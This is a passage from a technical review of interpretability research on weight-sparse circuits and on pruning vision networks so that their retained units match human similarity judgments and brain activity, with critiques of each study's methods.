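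The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the text. Performance on the tasks held up when every node outside the circuits was set to its average value, but fell sharply when the circuits' own nodes were ablated. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single weights in weight-sparse models often have a clear function, far more often than in dense models.

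Zhang's results suggest caution about measuring circuit size by counting connections, because a sparse network has fewer of them everywhere. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparsely trained models than in the dense one on two of three language tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

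But Drori also found that these circuits can misrepresent the model. Some nodes had a different role in the circuit than in the whole model, such as one that responded to male names in the model and to female names in the circuit. The same search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Preventing LayerNorm from amplifying the remaining nodes made circuits much larger, so it is unclear how much of the 16-fold difference would remain under Zhang's stricter rules.

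Zhang attributes the contrast to the fact that sparse training can organize a network's computation around a small number of connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organized. Wanda and magnitude pruning both select weights without regard to which class they serve, so there is no reason to expect either method to separate the classes. Zhang also cites work by Satvik Golechha and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks to have weights that divide into groups. Those networks had smaller class circuits, but the groups were no more specialized for particular classes.

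Another approach largely preserves the trained network's behaviour but describes the network with different units. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) rewrites the weights of a trained language model as products of sparse matrices. According to Zhang, this also gives smaller circuits at the same fidelity. Pruning keeps the original units, so any concept that dense training spread over many of them remains spread across those that survive.

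*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that sparse training takes much more computation than ordinary training, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. The comparison with Zhang's results is also indirect, because Gao and colleagues studied language models on very simple tasks. Training DeiT-III with sparse weights from the start and extracting the same class circuits would be a much better test.

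Zhang's findings cover only unstructured pruning in two closely related vision transformers. Removing whole filters from a convolutional network could have a different effect because it removes nodes as well as connections. A class circuit might then shrink simply because some of its nodes are gone, so researchers would need to count the circuit's remaining nodes both in total and as a share of all nodes left in the network.

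## What do units encode that are kept because they match human judgments or brain activity?

Pruning usually keeps the units that a network needs for its own task. It can also keep the units that help the network's similarities between images match people's judgments or activity in an area of the brain. Researchers at the University of Trento call this supervised pruning. A unit stays if removing it would make the match worse.

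Ordinary pruning criteria often disagree about which units matter, which is a reason to use an outside standard such as human judgments or brain activity. If a few hundred units can predict how people compare animals, those units may encode what people notice about animals.

### Matching two sets of distances

The method compares distances between images because people cannot list the features they use in a form that matches a network's units. For example, four photographs might show a robin on grass, an owl on a branch, a horse on grass and a zebra on sand. One unit might respond to feathers and another to grass, each with an activation of 2 or 0. The network's distance between two images is the sum of the differences in each unit's activation. People's distances are on a scale from 0 to 10.

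| Pair | People | Feather unit alone | Grass unit alone | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and owl | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Robin and horse | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robin and zebra | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Owl and horse | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Owl and zebra | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Horse and zebra | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with people | – | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 0.5 with both units, 1 with only the feather unit, and −0.5 with only the grass unit. Supervised pruning therefore keeps the feather unit and removes the grass unit, even though the grass unit responds just as clearly to something people can name. A third unit that responded equally to all four animals might be labeled "animal", but it would add nothing to any distance, so keeping it would not improve the correlation.

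Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, applied the method to the last hidden layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. The layer has 4,096 units:

1. Remove one unit, recalculate the match, and put the unit back. Repeat this for every unit.
2. Rank the units by how far the match fell without them.
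3. Start with an empty layer and add the units in that order, recalculating the match each time.
4. Keep the units that were in the layer when the match was highest.

They compare two images by correlating their lists of activations instead of adding up differences. They report the match as R², the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of 0.25.

### Why unchanged activations help

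Earlier work had improved the match by reweighting, which gives each unit a weight fitted to people's ratings:

```
similarity of images k and j = sum over units i of w_i × f_ki × f_ji
```

Here f_ki is the activation of unit i for image k. The weights can take any value, including negative ones. A unit with a weight of −3 makes two images count as less similar when both activate it strongly, which is hard to reconcile with any label for the unit.

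Supervised pruning only keeps or removes units, with no fine-tuning, so the retained units respond exactly as they did in the dense network. Top-activating images and labels collected before pruning therefore still apply. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025) gives this as the reason that explanation methods are easier to use after pruning than after reweighting.

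The pruned layer also remained more useful for classification. Without retraining, VGG-19 kept an ImageNet accuracy of 56% to 66% after pruning, compared with at most 9% after standard reweighting. But reweighting with only positive weights did almost as well as pruning, so negative weights probably caused most of the drop in accuracy under standard reweighting.

### Predicting judgments about new images

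The human judgments are similarity ratings for every pair of photographs within each of six sets of 120. Tarigopula and colleagues chose the units using 96 photographs from each set and tested the match on the other 24, repeating this five times with different test photographs. The table gives the average R² for the test photographs.

| Images | All 4,096 units | Reweighted | Pruned | Units kept |
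|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 557 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 605 |
| Mixed | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 830 |

Pruning improved the match in all six sets while keeping 14% to 20% of the units. Reweighting the retained units afterwards made the predictions worse in every set. Tarigopula and colleagues conclude that the network already gives the relevant features about the right strength, and that the other units dilute them.

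This is good evidence that the retained units are useful as a group, but much weaker evidence that any one of them is. When Tarigopula and colleagues used a different search, removing units one at a time and re-ranking the rest after each removal, they reached the same R² of 0.75 for animals with about 400 units instead of 800. At least half of the units in the larger set were therefore unnecessary for the match.

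Two further tests give some idea of what the animal set encodes. Tarigopula and colleagues ran 398 new animal pictures through the network. When they used only the retained units, birds became more similar to other birds and less similar to other animals, and the same was true of fish, reptiles and the other groups. The groups also matched more closely with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of kinds.

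The second test used images for which the correct class was missing from the network's top five predictions. When such an image did not show an animal, the dense network predicted an animal class 5% of the time, and the pruned network did so 30% of the time. The retained units evidently push the network towards animal classes in general, but they did not make it better at telling when an animal was present.

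### Matching brain activity

Tarigopula and colleagues then replaced the ratings with brain recordings from volunteers who had looked at photographs in a scanner that measures activity through changes in blood flow. The distance between two images is small for a brain area if they produce similar patterns of activity there. The recordings covered eight areas and two sets of 144 images, each set seen by different people.

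Units chosen with one image set improved the match to the recordings for the other set in 30 of 32 comparisons. The average correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.13 in the last hidden layer and from 0.09 to 0.14 in the output layer. These gains are small, and a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation, although noise in the recordings limits how well any model could do.

Whole feature maps did better in one area, the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognise objects. With pruned maps from the thirteenth convolutional layer, the correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.34 for one image set and from 0.17 to 0.24 for the other.

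The output layer is the only layer where every unit has a known label, the name of its class. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, pruning kept only seven of the 1,000 output units in one image set. Their labels were "geyser", "volcano", "killer whale", "steel arch bridge", "steam locomotive", "electric locomotive" and "strainer".

It is hard to tell from this list that the area responds to faces. Tarigopula and colleagues point out that the match depends on how the seven units vary together across the images, and that the area need not be sensitive to what defines each class. The list may also be partly due to chance, because they chose these units to fit all 144 images, leaving none for testing. For the other image set, they selected ten units.

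To find which parts of an image support a network's match with a brain area, researchers covered one patch at a time and recalculated the image's distances to all the other images. A patch mattered if covering it lowered the match. In an outdoor scene, covering the sky lowered the match with the ventral temporal cortex, but only in the pruned network. For an area that responds to places, the heatmap marked a person's face in the dense network but not in the pruned one. Leaving the face unmarked makes sense for a place area, though this is only one example.

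### Scoring feature maps

Covering patches is slow, and someone has to choose their size. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, remove feature maps instead. They score each of the 512 maps in VGG-16's last convolutional layer with the Alignment Importance Score (AIS):

```
AIS of map k = match with all maps − match without map k
```

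The match is a rank correlation between the network's similarities and people's. If the correlation is 0.600 with all the maps and 0.598 without map k, the AIS is 0.002. A negative score means the match improves without the map.

Truong and colleagues tested two versions of the network, one trained on ImageNet and one on Ecoset, another large photograph collection. In all 12 combinations of network and image set, the highest-scoring maps predicted held-out ratings better than the full set of 512 did. This test was easier than Tarigopula and colleagues' because it held out a fifth of the pairs rather than a fifth of the images. Truong and colleagues had therefore already used the images in the test pairs to choose the maps.

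A map's importance depended on what people were comparing. In the ImageNet network, the maps' importance scores for fruits and vegetables correlated at 0.67, but most other pairs of image sets correlated between −0.2 and 0.2. No map was very important on its own, since average scores rarely exceeded 0.001.

To make a heatmap for one image, Truong and colleagues calculate the scores from that image's similarities to the other 119. They set negative scores to zero, scale the rest to add up to 1, and use the results as weights to average the image's feature maps. Scores of 0.003, 0.001 and −0.002 become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The heatmap therefore leaves out any feature map that makes the match worse, whatever that map responds to.

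The heatmaps often marked animals' faces, the centres of fruits and the lower parts of vehicles. For a truck with peppers painted on its side, the heatmap marked the wheels. Truong and colleagues find this reasonable because wheels and undersides help distinguish trucks from buses, motorcycles and trains. They also show less sensible heatmaps for every image set. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2025) note in the journal version, *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, that making the heatmaps involves no test on held-out data, so the evidence that high-scoring maps predict ratings does not extend to each individual heatmap.

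They also compared the heatmaps with the output of TranSalNet, a model that predicts where people look. They took the top 5% of pixels from each and calculated how much more likely a pixel was to be in the heatmap's top 5% if it was in TranSalNet's.

| Images | Times more likely (ImageNet network) |
|---|---|
| Animals | 28.2 |
| Mixed | 14.4 |
| Fruits | 9.9 |
| Vegetables | 7.1 |
| Furniture | 6.5 |
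| Vehicles | 6.4 |

The overlap is smaller than these ratios suggest. In a single image, a ratio of 6.4 means that the two sets of pixels overlap by about a quarter, and 28.2 means about 60%. The results also varied widely between images. For the truck, the gaze model picked out the painted peppers. The parts of an image that attract the eye can therefore differ from those that support the match, but recorded eye movements from people making the comparisons would test this better.

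The heatmaps also depended on the training images. Heatmaps from the ImageNet and Ecoset networks had a median correlation of 0.80 for animals but only 0.56 for vegetables. In every set except animals, about one image in ten had a correlation below 0.2. Truong and colleagues recommend using both networks and checking the images on which they disagree.

### Different units for different categories

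Bavaresco and colleagues asked whether each category selects its own units. They pruned VGG-19 separately for each of the six image sets, this time using all 120 images, and measured the overlap between the retained units with the Dice score:

```
Dice = 2 × units in both sets / (units in the first + units in the second)
```

The fruit and vegetable sets had a Dice score of 0.28, and the other pairs, leaving out the mixed set, scored between 0.13 and 0.20. Chance alone gives 0.14 to 0.20 for sets of these sizes. For example, two random sets that each contain 17% of the layer share 17% of their units on average, which gives a score of 0.17. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that all the sets overlap more than chance would explain, but they use a chance level of 0.04 to 0.1, which is too low.

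Only fruits and vegetables clearly share more units than expected by chance, about 164 compared with 83. The other categories overlap about as much as random sets would.

They also report that about 37% of the 4,096 units were not retained for any of the five categories, and suggest that these units are irrelevant to human similarity judgments. Random sets of the same sizes would leave out about 39%, so the figure is not evidence that the network has a large group of irrelevant units.

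The choice of units within a category is not random. Bavaresco and colleagues divided the pairs in each set into similar and dissimilar ones, then split each group in half at random. The units chosen from the two halves of the similar pairs overlapped with Dice scores of 0.59 to 0.69. Units chosen from similar pairs overlapped much less with those chosen from dissimilar pairs, with scores of 0.21 to 0.37. One possible reason is that people compare a gorilla with a zebra by body shape, but with another ape by face or hair. All the halves used the same 120 photographs, so the experiment does not show whether new animal pictures would lead to the same choice of units.

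To find out what the retained units respond to, Bavaresco and colleagues ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and added up the activations of all the units in each set:

| Retained for | Images with the highest total | Images with the lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Animals, especially birds | Artefacts with straight, parallel lines |
| Fruits | Fruits | Artefacts with straight, parallel lines |
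| Furniture | Man-made objects with straight lines | Animals and dense vegetation |
| Vehicles | Vehicles and other man-made objects | Faces and parts of the body |

This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies of what the units encode, and it fits the pruned network's bias towards animal classes. But each total combines hundreds of units, and a few very active ones could determine which images rank highest. The comparison also lacks a control. Random units that happen to be active on fruit pictures might favour fruits just as much.

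### Units that rarely respond

Many units may be removed because they output zero for most images. In *Using deep neural networks for modeling representational spaces*, Truong and Hasson counted how often each unit in VGG-16's last hidden layer outputs exactly zero. In each of the six image sets, more than half of the units did so for over 80% of the images.

They then removed the most silent units first, without using the human ratings. The match dropped substantially only when less than 12% of the units remained. For furniture and vegetables, it improved until 24% and 41% of the units were left, respectively.

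A unit that is silent for almost every fruit picture hardly affects the distances between those pictures. Adding it barely changes the match to human judgments or brain activity, so supervised pruning may keep or remove it by chance. The same unit may respond strongly to dogs, and pruning for animals might keep it. Its removal therefore does not show that it encodes nothing, or that it encodes something people ignore.

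A fair comparison of retained and removed units would match them for how often they respond to the relevant images. Researchers could label every unit once in the dense network, for example with CLIP-Dissect, and compare the two groups' labels. The Trento studies instead describe the retained units as groups, without identifying what most individual units encode, and report almost nothing about the removed units.

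### A network that sees highlights as people do

In *Identifying specular highlights*, Prokott and Fleming (2022) went further in testing what the retained parts do. They trained a convolutional network on 156,885 computer-generated images to pick out highlights, the bright reflections that make a surface look glossy. Highlights are easy to confuse with pale markings on the surface.

People then judged selected pixels in 240 images. Many were chosen because a simple brightness threshold gave the wrong answer for them. The network predicted people's answers better than either the threshold or the correct answers did, so it made some of the same mistakes as people.

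Prokott and Fleming used a genetic algorithm to choose which connections to delete so that the network's answers would be closer to people's. The algorithm tries many combinations of deletions and builds new combinations from the best ones. The best pruned network shared 68% of its variance with human judgments, more than the unpruned network did. This was unstructured pruning, which removes individual connections rather than whole units, so what the network encoded depended on the combination of connections that remained.

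Some units in the network pruned to match human judgments resembled measures of the surface's three-dimensional shape, which earlier research had linked to how people perceive gloss. But when Prokott and Fleming switched units off, the shape-related ones were no more important than the others for making the network respond like people. A unit can therefore survive this pruning and resemble something people use without being the reason for the match. The network also failed to reproduce people's reactions to highlights that had been rotated out of line with the surface.

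### Different explanations for the same behaviour

If the retained units showed what people use to judge images, different networks that predict those judgments equally well should give similar explanations. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people rated for how authentic they looked.

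They trained a small add-on for each of six pretrained networks to predict the ratings, leaving the networks' weights unchanged. They did this ten times per network with different random starting values and training images. Before making Grad-CAM heatmaps, they pruned feature maps whose removal reduced the prediction error. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 across the networks, against an estimated maximum of about 0.82.

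The networks differed in how well their predictions captured authenticity apart from image quality. People's ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity well by tracking quality alone. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part that quality explained, the correlation between prediction and authenticity was 0.01 for VGG-16, 0.03 for VGG-19, and 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. EfficientNet-B3's predictions had the lowest correlation with the authenticity ratings before this adjustment, but they captured more of what was specific to authenticity than either VGG network's predictions did.

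Training the same network repeatedly gave similar heatmaps, with average Grad-CAM correlations of 0.78 to 0.99. Some of this similarity was due to the method, because only the add-on changed between runs. Heatmaps from different networks generally agreed only weakly. Barlow Twins and DenseNet-161 predicted the ratings almost equally well (0.62 and 0.63). But when Re Depaolini and Hasson made heatmaps by covering small patches of the images, the average correlation between networks was near zero for every pair except the two VGGs.

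Heatmaps made by covering patches are noisy, so some of the disagreement may come from the method. Grad-CAM heatmaps agreed somewhat better. Even so, Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such explanations are weak evidence of how people make judgments. A stable heatmap may reflect only what one network has learned.

The researchers responded by averaging the predictions of all 60 trained versions, which raised the correlation with people to 0.73. Covering patches of an image can produce a heatmap for the whole group, but this takes several hours per image. Combining the networks also cannot establish which cue people use, because an average may mix several cues that no person combines.

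### Would the best match identify the right model?

The Trento researchers can reply that their retained units predict judgments about new images, and sometimes by new people, so the match is not just an accident of the data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, show why this may not be enough. They used a task in which people see three images and choose the odd one out, and tested whether good predictions identify the right model:

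1. Fit each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices, using a linear transformation that can mix all the units in its final layer.
2. Use one fitted network to generate artificial choices that are as variable as people's.
3. Fit all 20 original networks to the artificial choices from scratch.
4. Check whether the network that produced the choices is the best at predicting new ones.

With 100,000 choices, the comparison identified the network that had produced the data less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it was right less than 80% of the time, while guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were also systematic, and the comparison often picked one network when another had produced the data. More flexible fitting improved predictions of human choices but made the right network harder to identify.

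Avitan and Golan did not test supervised pruning, which is less flexible than a transformation that mixes units. They also asked which network is right, rather than which units within it. But pruning still involves choosing from an enormous number of possible sets of units. The two searches matched people's animal judgments equally well, one with 400 units and the other with 800, which suggests a similar problem.

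A similar simulation could measure how serious this problem is. Researchers could pick 800 units at random, use them to generate artificial similarity ratings with realistic noise, then run supervised pruning on those ratings and count how many of the 800 units it recovers. If it recovered only half, labels for the retained units would be a poor guide to the features people use to judge similarity.

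Avitan and Golan suggest limiting fitting more tightly, using models with more human-like assumptions built in, and testing with images on which the candidate models disagree. The last suggestion would be easy to apply to pruning. If one set of retained units represents a robin and a toy robin as similar and another equally good set represents them as dissimilar, asking people how similar the two are would help decide between the sets.
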